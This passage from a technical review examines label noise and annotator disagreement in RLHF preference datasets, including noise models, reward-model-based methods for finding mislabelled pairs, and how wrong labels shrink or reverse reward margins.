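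When people prefer different responses to a question with a checkable answer, it is hard to dispute that some of them made a mistake. They need not have made one when the request has several reasonable readings. For example, one HelpSteer2 prompt asks the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. In the first response, the model describes itself as robust and scalable, and in the second, it displays a command prompt and waits for input.

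Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences of this kind, and that factors such as length, complexity or an unclear request influence over 75% of them. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, go further and argue that datasets should preserve legitimate disagreement for its own sake. They call a label an error only if it has an invalid cause, such as carelessness, misunderstood instructions or a faulty interface, and want developers to publish every annotator's choice. If they are right, a label can be mis-ranked only relative to a stated reading of the prompt or a stated group of people.

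The 75% figure is less certain than it looks because the researchers inferred the causes of disagreement from the responses and did not ask the annotators. For example, two responses may differ visibly in length, but the annotators may have disagreed because one of them clicked carelessly. When three of the researchers classified the same pairs, they agreed only moderately on the causes (κ just under 0.6).

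*Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people in Malaysia accept more than one response to the same prompt. The answer to a question about the year of independence, for example, can depend on the reader, because Malaya became independent in 1957 but Malaysia, which includes Sabah and Sarawak, was formed in 1963. Twenty participants judged responses to 107 prompts on local topics. Three participants saw each prompt with three responses and could accept any number of them. On 85 prompts (79%), at least two of the three participants accepted two or more of the same responses. A procedure that keeps only the most accepted response would discard the other responses they agreed on.

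The 79% figure depends heavily on how readily people accepted responses. Participants accepted 65% of them. If each had accepted responses independently at that rate, regardless of content, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority support. The participants' written explanations are therefore better evidence of distinct local viewpoints. A person who accepts two responses may also still clearly prefer one. The experiment does show that a rejected response in a preference pair may be one that most people would have found acceptable.

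A third position is that some labels express no preference at all. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) start from 1960s survey research, which found that people often gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart. They look for similar instability in PRISM, a dataset of rated chatbot conversations (unrelated to the training method of the same name). One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions.

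Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which one person's ratings of the same exchange differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, meaning ratings with no opinion behind them, and 14 as constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever consideration comes to mind. For example, one annotator gave 87 and later 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

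Since the researchers selected these cases for their inconsistency, the proportions don't apply to labels in general. A rating on a 100-point scale is also harder to repeat than a choice, because someone can score both responses 20 points lower on another day and still prefer the same one.

In PluriHarms, a second dataset, people rated how harmful various prompts were. Excluding the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts, and the more consistent half of annotators gave ratings about 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency shifts ratings in one direction rather than adding random noise. Part of the effect may come from the scale, because a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether excluding inconsistent annotators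 would improve a reward model.

Suppose three of five annotators choose A and two choose B. If the disagreement comes from error and the majority is right, the two labels for B mis-rank the pair. If the disagreement reflects legitimate differences in preference, those labels are correct for people who prefer B, and the pair is ambiguous for the group as a whole. If the annotators had no stable preference, changing a label from B to A only replaces one arbitrary answer with another.

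Asking the same annotators to judge the same pair again would help to distinguish these cases. Annotators who disagree because their values differ should repeat their choices, while those who slipped or had no opinion will often change them. But annotators can also repeat their choices because they interpret "helpful" differently, with one looking for information and another for emotional support, and then the rubric needs repair. Most preference datasets don't allow this check because their developers rarely asked anyone to judge the same response twice.

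### Estimated noise in public datasets

Pan and colleagues used Cleanlab, a software library that flags labels likely to be wrong, to estimate the noise in five public datasets. Their noise ratio is the share of samples that Cleanlab flagged.

| Dataset | Annotator | Samples | Flagged | Estimated noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Humans and AI | 118,251 | 1,702 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | Humans | 28,264 | 1,013 | 3.58% |
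| UltraFeedback | AI | 97,816 | 5,957 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | Humans | 321,600 | 125,334 | 38.97% |
| SHP | Humans | 355,456 | 169,809 | 47.77% |

These percentages are not measured rates of mis-ranking, because Cleanlab flags only potential errors, which it finds by comparing the labels with a model's predictions. The paper's experiments also treat each prompt and response as a separate sample instead of comparing two responses. For HelpSteer, a response counts as positive if its helpfulness score is above the median and negative otherwise. Two responses on the same side of the median get the same label, so we can't tell from this version of the data whether an annotator mis-ranked them.

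The two highest estimates, for HH-RLHF and SHP (a collection of preferences from online forums), are the hardest to interpret. The paper's appendix explains how the researchers converted the ratings in HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF into positive and negative labels, but not how they labelled these two datasets, which record choices between responses. If every chosen response counted as positive and every rejected one as negative, a classifier that evaluates one response at a time would flag a good response that lost to an excellent one as mislabelled. A classifier that could only guess would contradict about half of the labels, so an estimate near 48% could arise without any annotator errors.

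A low estimate doesn't prove the labels are clean either. If annotators share a bias, a classifier can learn it from their labels and will then fail to flag the labels it affected. This matters particularly for UltraFeedback, where one AI judge produced all the labels.

### Three models of label noise

Experiments on noisy preferences need a rule for producing wrong labels. The simplest is symmetric flipping, which reverses each correct label with the same probability ε. This is a reasonable model of misclicks, which are as likely on an obvious pair as on a close one.

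Under Bradley–Terry choice noise, the label favours the worse response with probability σ(−|true gap|). Fang and colleagues model this noise by giving each response a fixed reward plus a random amount, drawn from the same distribution for every response, and having the annotator pick the higher total. If an annotator also misclicks with probability ε, the chance of a wrong label becomes ε + (1 − 2ε) × σ(−|true gap|).

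| True gap | Flipping, ε = 0.1 | Bradley–Terry | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 48% | 48% |
| 1 | 10% | 27% | 32% |
| 3 | 10% | 5% | 14% |

Flipping labels barely changes the error rate at a gap of 0.1, where the label is already close to a coin toss, but nearly triples it at a gap of 3.

In the most general case, the probability of a labeling error depends on the pair. Pan and colleagues call this instance-dependent noise and write the error probability as a function ρ(x) of the sample x. For preference data, x includes the prompt and both responses, so ρ can depend on length, subject or difficulty as well as on the true gap between the responses. Flipping and Bradley–Terry noise are special cases in which ρ never exceeds one half. A bias shared by annotators can push ρ above one half, and then adding votes makes the majority label more likely to be wrong. For example, if each of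 five independent annotators has a 60% chance of choosing a polished but wrong answer, the majority will choose it 68% of the time.

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, combined several kinds of noise in a simulated annotator. B-Pref is a benchmark in which simulated robots learn to walk or handle objects from comparisons between short clips of their behaviour. The simulator contains a true reward for every time step, so the researchers know which clip is better. The program produces each label in four steps:

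1. If the total reward of both clips is below a threshold, it skips the pair.
2. If the two totals differ by less than a second threshold, it records a tie by giving each clip half of the label.
3. Otherwise, it chooses A with probability σ(β × (R of A − R of B)), where R is a clip's total reward. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows it approaches a perfect ranking.
4. It reverses the choice with probability ε.

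To imitate short-sightedness, the program multiplies the reward at step t of a clip with H steps by γ^(H − t). When γ is below 1, the end of the clip counts more than the beginning. Suppose clip A earns 2, 1 and 0 over three steps and clip B earns 0, 1 and 1.8. A is better, with a total reward of 3 against 2.8 for B. At γ = 0.9, however, the weighted totals are 2.52 for A and 2.70 for B. If β is very large and ε is zero, the program picks B every time. This noise depends on the pair, and repeating the question would not expose it. Prefix bias in text has the opposite effect, giving too much weight to the beginning.

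Lee and colleagues tested one imperfection at a time, with β = 1 for choice noise, ε = 0.1 for mistakes and γ = 0.9 for short-sightedness. The two learning methods they compared performed well with skipped pairs and ties but often poorly with mistakes or choice noise. On a difficult task with a four-legged robot, skipping pairs or recording ties worked better than ranking every pair perfectly. In this setting at least, an annotation scale without a tie option can lose useful information even if nobody makes a mistake.

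Researchers still use B-Pref's noise. *To Go Far, Go Together* (Kim and Choi, 2026), for example, uses it to test robot policies for users with different preferences. But B-Pref's noise settings are convenient choices, not measurements of human annotators. A method that withstands 10% random flips may still fail when most annotators share a bias.

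## How doubtful pairs are found

Checking every label by hand would cost about as much as collecting the dataset again, so developers often use trained reward models to choose which labels to check. Because a reward model learns the patterns that most labels share, a label that still conflicts with its scores after training is more likely than average to be wrong.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) ran an early, detailed test of this idea in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, using HH-RLHF, which contains about 170,000 comparisons. They kept a tenth of the pairs for validation and trained on the rest.

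### Preference strength from ten reward models

The researchers trained ten reward models on the same pairs, each time in a different random order. Every model started from the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. For each pair, they took the ten margins d1 to d10 and calculated

preference strength = (d1 + … + d10) / 10,

spread = √(average of (d − preference strength)²).

The table gives three of their examples.

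| Request | Chosen response | Rejected response | Preference strength | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to study efficiently for a test | "That's a tough one." | A paragraph of study advice | −5.86 | 0.75 |
| Help with an outdoor running routine | Asks what kind of running | Asks what kind of program | 0.0027 | 0.22 |
| A singer's home address | Refuses | Gives an address | 9.16 | 0.99 |

The first label looks like a plain mistake. The two responses in the second pair differ little in quality, and the pair's preference strength is about a hundredth of its spread, so the ten models probably split almost evenly on which is better.

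About 25% of the HH-RLHF training pairs had a preference strength below zero. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) report about 15% for OpenAI's summarization dataset in the peer-reviewed version of the study, *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*. They take these negative values as a sign of incorrect labels. However, their ordinary reward model agreed with only about 70% of the original validation labels, which it had never seen. A model with that accuracy would contradict many training labels too, whether the model or the label was wrong.

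The 25% figure also depends on when training stops. After the first pass through the data, accuracy on the training pairs kept rising while validation accuracy stalled or fell. With longer training, a model learns more of the individual labels, including wrong ones, and the margins on the mislabeled pairs turn positive. A small share of negative margins can therefore result from either clean data or overtraining.

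When Wang, Zheng and colleagues sorted the pairs by preference strength and divided them into 20 groups, the spread of the models' margins was smallest in the middle groups and largest at the two ends. They suggest that the models tend to disagree on strong preferences and serious errors. Scale may explain some of this pattern. If one run produces margins 10% larger than another, the two will differ by 0.9 points on a margin of 9 but by only 0.01 on a margin of 0.1. In the two extreme examples above, the spread is 11% and 13% of the preference strength, and all ten models very probably ranked the responses the same way. A large spread is therefore a poor way to find ambiguous pairs. The number of models that favour each response would be a better guide.

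### The comparison with GPT-4

As an independent check, the researchers had GPT-4 label the validation pairs. They sorted the pairs by preference strength, split them into groups of 500 and compared GPT-4's labels with the original ones. The labels matched for 16.4% of pairs in the group with the lowest preference strength, 54.4% in the group closest to zero and 95.6% in the group with the highest.

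Each group contains only about 3% of the validation set, so the 16.4% applies only to the labels with the most negative margins. If GPT-4's agreement with the labels rises steadily from 16% at the lowest margins to 54% at zero, it averages about 35% over all the pairs with negative margins. GPT-4 would then agree with the reward models on roughly two thirds of those pairs.

The middle group helps show whether near-zero margins come from real ties or from differences that the reward models missed. If GPT-4 and the annotators always agree on clear pairs and agree half the time on ties, their 54.4% agreement implies that only about 9% of the pairs in this group are clear. The share could be higher if GPT-4 or the annotators often misjudge clear pairs.

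GPT-4 is an imperfect judge of preference pairs. Wang, Zheng and colleagues report that it agreed with human judges 91% of the time, and that the humans agreed with each other 93% of the time, but these comparisons were between outputs of trained policies. They were probably much easier than the original HH-RLHF pairs, on which agreement was only about 63%. GPT-4 also followed written instructions to ignore length and value empathy and respect, so an annotator with other priorities could disagree with it without making a mistake.

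### Training on one tenth at a time

The researchers also sorted the training pairs by preference strength, divided them into ten equal parts and trained a new reward model on each. They tested all ten models on the original validation labels.

| Part of the training data | Validation accuracy of a model trained on it alone |
|---|---|
| Lowest 20% | Below chance |
| 20% to 40% | About 50% |
| 40% to 90% | Well above chance |
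| Highest 10% | Above chance, but not the best |

They call the lowest fifth of pairs incorrect, the next fifth ambiguous and the rest normal. When they reversed the labels in each of the two lowest tenths and trained again, the models performed about as well as those trained on normal data. They conclude that the wrong labels had hidden useful information in these pairs.

The second result adds less evidence than it seems to. The Bradley–Terry loss stays the same if every label is reversed and every score changes sign. If a model trained on the original labels ranks 40% of the validation pairs correctly, a model trained on the reversed labels should therefore rank about 60% correctly. Since the first models scored below chance, models trained on reversed labels were almost certain to score above it.

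The below-chance result shows that the labels with the lowest margins contradict the pattern in most of the data, but not that they are mistakes. Suppose 75% of annotators prefer short answers, 25% prefer long ones, and all of them choose honestly and carefully. The ten models would learn to favour short answers and assign negative margins to the labels from annotators who prefer long ones. A new model trained on those labels alone would favour long answers and score below chance on a validation set where most labels favour short ones. Reversing the labels would raise its accuracy, even though none of the original labels was a mistake.

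### How often a contradicted label is wrong

Bayes' rule gives the chance that a contradicted label is wrong. Assume that every pair has a better response, that 25% of labels favour the worse one, and that the reward model ranks 15% of pairs wrongly. Assume also that the two kinds of error are independent. The model then contradicts a wrong label in 0.25 × 0.85, or 21.25%, of pairs and a correct label in 0.75 × 0.15, or 11.25%. Altogether it contradicts 32.5% of the labels, so the share of these that are wrong is

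0.2125 / 0.325 = 65%.

About one contradicted label in three is therefore correct. Reversing all the contradicted labels would correct 21.25% of the dataset's labels and make another 11.25% wrong, leaving 15% wrong in total. This equals the model's error rate, because every label would then match the model's ranking. If experts rechecked only the contradicted labels and made no mistakes, they would examine about a third of the data and correct 85% of the wrong labels.

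The result depends heavily on the assumed error rates. In this example the model agrees with 67.5% of the labels, close to what the HH-RLHF models achieved. But it would agree with the same share if only 5% of the labels were wrong and the model ranked about 31% of pairs wrongly. In that case, 11% of the contradicted labels would be wrong, and reversing them all would introduce far more errors than it fixed. Developers cannot distinguish these two situations from the rate of contradiction alone, so they need some trusted labels to estimate how often the model is right.

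Label errors and model errors are also unlikely to be independent, because annotators and models both do worse on close pairs, and a model can learn an annotator's mistake from the label. In the next table, the label error rate stays at 25% and the model error rate at 15%, but how often both are wrong about the same pair varies.

| Pairs where both are wrong | Labels contradicted | Contradicted labels that are wrong | Wrong labels found |
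|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 62.5% | 100% |
| 3.75% (independent errors) | 32.5% | 65% | 85% |
| 10% | 20% | 75% | 60% |
| 15% | 10% | 100% | 40% |

As the model's errors overlap more with the labeling errors, a larger share of the labels it contradicts are wrong, but it also misses more wrong labels. In the last row, every label the model contradicts is wrong, but it misses 60% of the wrong labels because it agrees with them.

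These averages can hide groups of pairs where the method fails completely. Suppose annotators choose a polished but wrong answer over a plain but correct one in 600 of 1,000 pairs. A reward model that learns this preference may rank the polished answer first in all 1,000. Its rankings would then contradict only the 400 correct labels, and reversing those would increase the number of wrong labels from 600 to 1,000.

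An ensemble does little to prevent this, because averaging cannot remove a bias that all the models share. The ten models used by Wang, Zheng and colleagues would tend to learn the same bias, since they had the same starting model, architecture and training labels. If the models' errors were independent and each model was wrong on 15% of pairs, a majority vote would be wrong on fewer than 1%.

### Scoring pairs that the model has not seen

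Developers can easily remove one source of dependence, which is using a reward model to check labels it trained on. They can split the dataset into, say, ten folds, train a model on nine of them and use it to score the tenth, then repeat this with a new model for each fold until they have scored every fold.

Suppose the model in the Bayes example has memorized 40% of its training labels, right and wrong alike, and agrees with them whatever it would otherwise have predicted. It now contradicts 19.5% of the labels instead of 32.5%. Of the labels it contradicts, 65% are still wrong, but it finds only 51% of the wrong labels instead of 85%. Scoring held-out folds would restore the higher figure, minus a small loss because each model has less training data. Pairs with the same prompt should go in the same fold, because otherwise a model can learn about a held-out pair from its near-duplicates.

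Ten folds require ten training runs, as many as the ensemble, but only one model scores each pair. To average out noise as well, developers could train each of ten models on a different random half of the data. About five models would then score each pair without having seen its label. Comparing their scores would also show some of the variance from label sampling, which could not be seen by comparing the original ten models.

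The GPT-4 comparison used held-out pairs, but the 25% figure and the division into tenths used margins on training pairs. The agreement rates therefore may not apply exactly to the labels the researchers reversed. Held-out scoring also doesn't remove biases shared across the dataset, because a model learns them from every fold.

### What later methods need and what they confuse

Other methods look for doubtful labels with different evidence. Each needs something besides the preference pairs or accepts a particular kind of confusion.

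| Method | What it needs | What it can mistake for a wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Preference strength | Several trained reward models | A correct label where most similar labels are wrong |
| Influence functions | Trusted comparisons and a gradient for every pair | A preference that the trusted comparisons don't represent |
| PLC-DPO | An ordinary DPO run | A tie, or a correct label with a small margin |
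| Skywork-Reward-V2 curation | Human annotators, AI judges and two reward models | A preference that conflicts with the written guidelines |

Influence functions, a technique from robust statistics, estimate how a trained model would change if one training pair counted for slightly more. Developers first collect a small set of comparisons they trust. The effect of a training pair on the loss over this set is approximately

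influence = −g(trusted) · H⁻¹ g(pair),

where g(trusted) and g(pair) are the gradients of the two losses with respect to the model's parameters, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. A positive value means that giving the pair more weight would increase the loss on the trusted comparisons, so its label deserves a check.

Under Bradley–Terry, the size of a pair's gradient is proportional to 1 − σ(margin). This factor is 0.88 at a margin of −2 and 0.12 at a margin of 2, so labels that the model strongly contradicts tend to have more influence. Influence also depends on the gradient's direction, so a contradicted label that has no bearing on the trusted comparisons gets an influence near zero, whether it is right or wrong. The matrix H is too large to calculate exactly for a language model, so developers have to approximate it. The results also depend on the preferences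 of whoever made the trusted comparisons. If those people like short answers, a careful label in favour of a long answer can appear harmful.

### PLC-DPO's use of the policy's margin

Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, look for wrong labels while DPO is training the policy, without any separate reward model. After a short warm-up with ordinary DPO, their method takes the margin m of each pair from the policy's implicit reward and standardizes it:

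z = (m − running mean of margins) / running standard deviation.

It then scores three possible states for each pair: "clean" (the label is right), "flip" (the label is reversed), and "tie" (the pair has no clear preference).

clean = log(starting weight) + z / τ1

flip = log(starting weight) − z / τ1

tie = log(starting weight) − |z| / τ2

The constants τ1 and τ2 control how quickly the scores change with z. A softmax exponentiates the scores and divides by their sum, giving weights that add up to 1. The weights determine how much the next training step follows the label, reverses it or holds the two responses together. Cho and colleagues stress that the weights are not calibrated probabilities.

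Suppose the running mean is 1, the standard deviation is 0.8 and a pair has a margin of 0.2. Then z is −1. With equal starting weights and both constants set to 1, the flip weight is 0.79 and the other two are 0.11 each. The method would give the most weight to reversing this label, even though the policy's positive margin supports it, because most other margins are larger. If the margins are spread evenly around their mean, half the pairs will have a negative z, however clean the data are.

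To test how well PLC-DPO detects reversed labels, the researchers reversed 20% of the labels in UltraFeedback. They measured detection with the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which here is the chance that a randomly chosen reversed pair gets a higher flip weight than a randomly chosen unmodified one. PLC-DPO reached 0.731, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The average flip weight was 0.473 for reversed labels and 0.197 for the others.

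Detection was much worse in a second test, in which Cho and colleagues reversed the labels of what they call hard pairs. The AUROC was 0.293 with 5% of labels reversed, 0.368 with 10%, 0.493 with 20% and 0.592 with 30%. At the two lower rates, the reversed labels tended to get lower flip weights than the untouched ones, with respective averages of 0.074 and 0.275 in the 5% test. They point out that the untouched labels include natural errors, which could explain some of the high flip weights in that group. Those errors cannot explain why the method gave such low weights to the deliberately reversed labels. Success on random flips is therefore weak evidence that a detector will find the errors that arise on difficult pairs.

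PLC-DPO also has trouble separating ties from reversals. The researchers replaced 30% of the pairs with ties, meaning pairs whose two responses had equal scores in the original data, and examined them with a policy trained on unmodified UltraFeedback. The average tie weight was 0.084 for ordinary pairs and 0.094 for ties, while the average flip weight rose more, from 0.127 to 0.194. The flip weight also identified ties slightly better than the tie weight did, with an AUROC of 0.659 against 0.619.

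Because the policy's own margin decides which labels to reverse, early mistakes could reinforce themselves. Cho and colleagues tested this by extending the warm-up from 7% to 30% of training, and the AUROC for random flips barely changed, at 0.734. This suggests that early mistakes were not the main problem in that setting. But Cho and colleagues accept that the margin can still be misleading when the policy and the reference model share a systematic error.

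### Relabelling by people and models together

A more expensive approach uses models to find doubtful pairs and other judges to relabel them. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applied it to 40 million public preference pairs in two stages.

The first stage covered about a million pairs in eight rounds. A language model wrote notes on each pair, including how objective and controversial the choice was and what a good response should contain. Human annotators checked these notes and judged a small set of pairs with the help of search engines, code execution and language models. The team used the annotators' labels as a test set and trained a reward model on labels from AI judges.

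In each round, the team looked for unverified pairs similar to those the reward model had handled badly. If the model gave a human label a probability p of 0.5 or less, they retrieved eight similar pairs. Otherwise they retrieved 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, which is four pairs when p is 0.6 and one when p is 0.9. AI judges then labelled the retrieved pairs, using instructions that included similar human-labelled examples.

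The second stage used no further human labels. The team sent a pair to the AI judges for a decision only when the best reward model disagreed with the pair's existing label. The team also trained a second reward model only on human-verified pairs and used its agreement as another filter. They kept 26 million pairs and discarded 14 million.

Sending the judges only the labels that the reward model contradicts saves a great deal of work, but a wrong label can go unnoticed if the reward model makes the same mistake. The second reward model reduces this risk because it is trained on more carefully checked labels, but it cannot eliminate the risk because it covers the same kinds of preference that the annotators verified.

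To test the discarded labels, the team reversed them and added pairs from that pool to the training data. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model's average over seven benchmarks rose from 85.8 to 88.6. On the Hard comparisons of RM-Bench, where the correct response is mostly known, accuracy rose from 86.5% to 93.5%. This is better evidence that labels were wrong than agreement with another judge. But Liu, Zeng and colleagues did not check the reversed pairs individually, and they warn that some discarded labels were probably correct.

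In a comparison of ways to relabel in a single round, filtering by AI judges alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, and filtering by human annotators raised it by 2.3. In a separate test of the human annotators' work, the reward model started at 71.0.

| What the annotators had | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and both responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also the notes on each pair | 72.1 | 1.1 |
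| Also search engines and other tools | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Each group of annotations covered a different sample of pairs. Models trained on the three samples already differed by up to 0.6 points before relabelling, so the 0.4-point gain could be due to chance. A second human opinion seems to help much more when the annotator can check facts and knows which qualities to look for.

### A minority view or a mistake

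The guidelines that make annotators more consistent can also remove legitimate differences in their preferences. Liu, Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol may miss minority preferences, because annotators must apply the qualities written down for each pair instead of their own taste. If the notes list detail as a desired quality, an annotator who follows them will overturn a label from someone who wanted a short answer.

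Methods that rely only on the recorded labels cannot always distinguish real disagreement from labelling mistakes. Imagine two datasets in which each pair has one long and one short answer, and a different random person labels each pair. In the first, 70% of people always prefer the long answer and 30% always prefer the short one. In the second, everyone prefers the long answer but picks the short one by mistake 30% of the time. In both datasets, 30% of labels favour the short answer, and the labels are otherwise the same. Preference strength, held-out scoring and PLC-DPO would therefore treat the datasets alike, although the labels for the short answer reflect real preferences in the first and mistakes in the second.

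Several votes on each pair would show that people disagree, but not why. Cho and colleagues compared PLC-DPO's tie weights with the annotators' votes in MultiPref. The average weight was 0.081 for unanimous pairs, 0.090 for divided pairs and 0.100 for pairs that most annotators considered a tie. These differences are statistically clear across some 10,000 pairs but far too small to classify an individual pair.

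Developers could tell the two imaginary datasets apart if the data recorded who labelled each pair. If each person labels two pairs, 30% of people in the first dataset will choose the short answer both times. In the second, where the choices are independent slips, only 9% (0.3 × 0.3) will do so. This comparison doesn't require anyone to judge the same pair twice.

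## What training does with doubtful pairs

Some wrong labels get past the checks and into the final training run. The damage they do depends mainly on whether similar pairs have correct labels and on how many times the model is trained on each pair.

### How strongly each pair affects the scores

Training changes the model's parameters in small steps, each in a direction that reduces the loss. For a pair with margin m, the loss is −log σ(m). The derivative of σ(m) is σ(m)(1 − σ(m)), so the derivative of the loss is

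−σ(m)(1 − σ(m)) / σ(m) = −(1 − σ(m)).

By the chain rule, the pair changes the parameters by an amount proportional to

(1 − σ(m)) × (∇r(chosen) − ∇r(rejected)),

where ∇r is the gradient of a response's score with respect to the parameters. The difference between the two gradients sets the direction of the change, which raises the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's. The factor 1 − σ(m) is the pair's weight. It equals the probability that the model currently gives to the response the annotator rejected.

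The weight is 0.05 at a margin of 3, 0.5 at zero and 0.95 at −3. A mislabelled pair that the model still ranks against the label, at a margin of −3, therefore has about twenty times the weight of a correctly labelled pair at a margin of 3. In a dataset with 900 such correct pairs and 100 such mislabelled ones, the weights add up to 43 and 95, so the wrong labels are 10% of the data but supply 69% of the weight.

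This weighting is useful when the labels are right, because training concentrates on what the model has not yet learned. But a wrong label that the model rightly contradicts gets the same weight as a correct label it has failed to learn, if their margins are equal. The weight cannot exceed 1, so even an absurd label counts at most twice as much as a pair the model scores as a tie.

Ambiguous pairs keep a weight near 0.5 for as long as the model scores the two responses about equally. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems*, point to the underlying difficulty that a binary label omits the size of the difference in reward. They train policies for problems such as choosing which customers a vehicle should visit, where a program can calculate the exact value of every solution. Two solutions whose rewards differ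 by 0.01 get the same label as two whose rewards differ by 10.

The gradient can then give more weight to the less important pair, the one with a negligible difference in reward. Both pairs start training with a margin of zero and a weight of 0.5. Suppose the policy soon reaches a margin of 3 on the pair with the large difference, while the other pair stays at zero. The pair with the negligible difference then has ten times the weight. Zhang, Hu and colleagues respond by giving more weight to pairs with larger reward gaps, which developers can't do directly with human preferences because nobody observes the true gap.

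Human labels on such close pairs are also nearly random. If the true gap is g and the model's score difference in favour of the better response is m, labels for the better response raise m and labels for the worse one lower it. The average effect has weight

σ(g)(1 − σ(m)) − (1 − σ(g))σ(m) = σ(g) − σ(m).

With g = 0.01 and m = 0, the average weight is 0.0025, while each label has a weight of 0.5 in one direction or the other. Over thousands of similar pairs the effects nearly cancel, but a training step uses only a small batch, so much of what ambiguous pairs contribute to any one step is noise. The exception is a pair of almost identical texts, which has little effect whatever its weight because the difference between the two texts' gradients is small.

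### Random reversals shrink the margins

The average effect is zero when σ(m) equals the share of labels that favour the better response. A model would learn this margin m from unlimited data if it were flexible enough to fit that share for every kind of pair.

Under symmetric flipping, an annotator's choice follows Bradley–Terry and is then reversed with probability ε. The share of labels for the better response becomes

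q = (1 − ε)σ(g) + ε(1 − σ(g)),

and the fitted margin is log(q / (1 − q)). With g = 2 and ε = 0.2, σ(g) is 0.88, q is 0.73 and the fitted margin is 0.99, about half the true gap. However large g becomes, q cannot exceed 1 − ε, so the fitted margin cannot exceed log((1 − ε)/ε). At ε = 0.2, that limit is log 4, or 1.39.

| True gap | Fitted margin, ε = 0.1 | Fitted margin, ε = 0.2 | Fitted margin, ε = 0.4 |
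|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 0.99 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 2.14 | 1.36 | 0.40 |
| Upper limit | 2.20 | 1.39 | 0.41 |

Every fitted margin in the table is positive. As long as ε is below one half, random reversals preserve the order of the responses and only bring their scores closer together. Small gaps shrink to about 1 − 2ε times their original size, which is 0.6 at ε = 0.2. Large gaps shrink much more, so a model trained on noisy labels scores an obvious error and a moderate flaw more alike than it should.

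This model would look well calibrated on new labels with the same error rate. It would still understate how often careful annotators prefer the better response, giving 73% instead of 88% when the true gap is 2.

Shrinkage causes ranking errors when data are limited, because the margins shrink while the estimation error stays about the same. Suppose a model has 100 labels on equivalent pairs with a true gap of 0.5. Without flips, the fitted margin is about 0.5 with a standard error of 0.21, and the chance that it has the wrong sign, which would reverse the ranking, is under 1%. At a flip rate of ε = 0.2, the expected margin falls to 0.30, the standard error is still about 0.20, and the chance of a reversed ranking rises to 7%. At ε = 0.4, the expected margin is 0.10 and the chance is 31%.

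Collecting more labels can make up for flipped ones. If a fraction ε of labels is flipped and the gap between two responses is small, developers need about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels to get the same reliability. That is 2.8 times as many at ε = 0.2 and 25 times as many at ε = 0.4.

### When most labels of one kind are wrong

More labels don't help if annotators make the same mistake on most pairs of one kind. If ρ is the probability that a label favours the worse response, the fitted margin is log((1 − ρ)/ρ), which is negative whenever ρ is above one half.

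Suppose annotators compare two answers to the question of whether the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. One says briefly that it isn't, because the wall is too narrow. The other confidently claims, over three paragraphs, that astronauts saw it. If annotators who don't check the facts choose the long answer 60% of the time, the fitted reward margin for the correct answer over the false one is log(0.4/0.6), or −0.41. With 1,000 such labels, the majority will almost certainly favor the false answer.

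A reward model also applies what it learns from these pairs to others. For example, a training set might contain 1,000 pairs, each with one correct and one false answer. In 900 pairs, the answers have the same length and style, and annotators choose the correct one 80% of the time. In the other 100, the correct answer is short and the false one is long and confident, and annotators choose the correct one 40% of the time. A simple reward model that gives one bonus for correctness and another for the long, confident style can fit both rates exactly, with a correctness bonus of log 4, or 1.39, and a style bonus of log 6, or 1.79.

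Only 24% of the labels in this set are wrong, but the model ranks long false answers above short correct ones. It will do so even on subjects that annotators know well, because it gives the same style bonus on every subject. If the errors were spread evenly, every margin would shrink but no ranking would change. A dataset's average error rate therefore doesn't show whether the model will rank answers correctly.

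Pan and colleagues express the general case as a theorem about the average training loss. For a sample x with error probability ρ(x), it is

(1 − ρ(x)) × loss on the true label + ρ(x) × loss on a wrong label.

They conclude that wrong labels dominate the gradient where ρ(x) is high, and that ordinary training therefore has to memorise them. The claim about the gradient holds for the long false answers, where ρ is 0.6. The claim about memorisation doesn't follow from the theorem, which concerns averages over all possible labels. A model can minimise that average without memorising any label, and when the label has only two values and ρ is below one half, a model at the minimum still ranks the pair correctly.

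Trained reward models do show the bias that such labels would produce, though its cause is harder to establish. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes a Bradley–Terry model built on Gemma 2B and trained on 40,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, a broad collection of preferences. On RM-Bench, the model ranked 76.4% of Easy comparisons correctly but only 33.6% of Hard ones, in which the flawed response is longer or better formatted. On the Hard subset, the correlation between response length and score was 0.49.

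Annotators may have preferred long wrong answers, as in the example. Or they may have preferred long answers only when those were better, and the model may then have relied on length because it is easier to detect than correctness. Duan and colleagues trained another model on the same labels with a different output layer, and its correlation with length was only 0.12. The labels alone therefore don't determine how much a model favours length. But Hard accuracy rose by only 2.7 points, still far below chance, so removing most of the correlation did not correct the rankings.

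### How wrong labels are memorised

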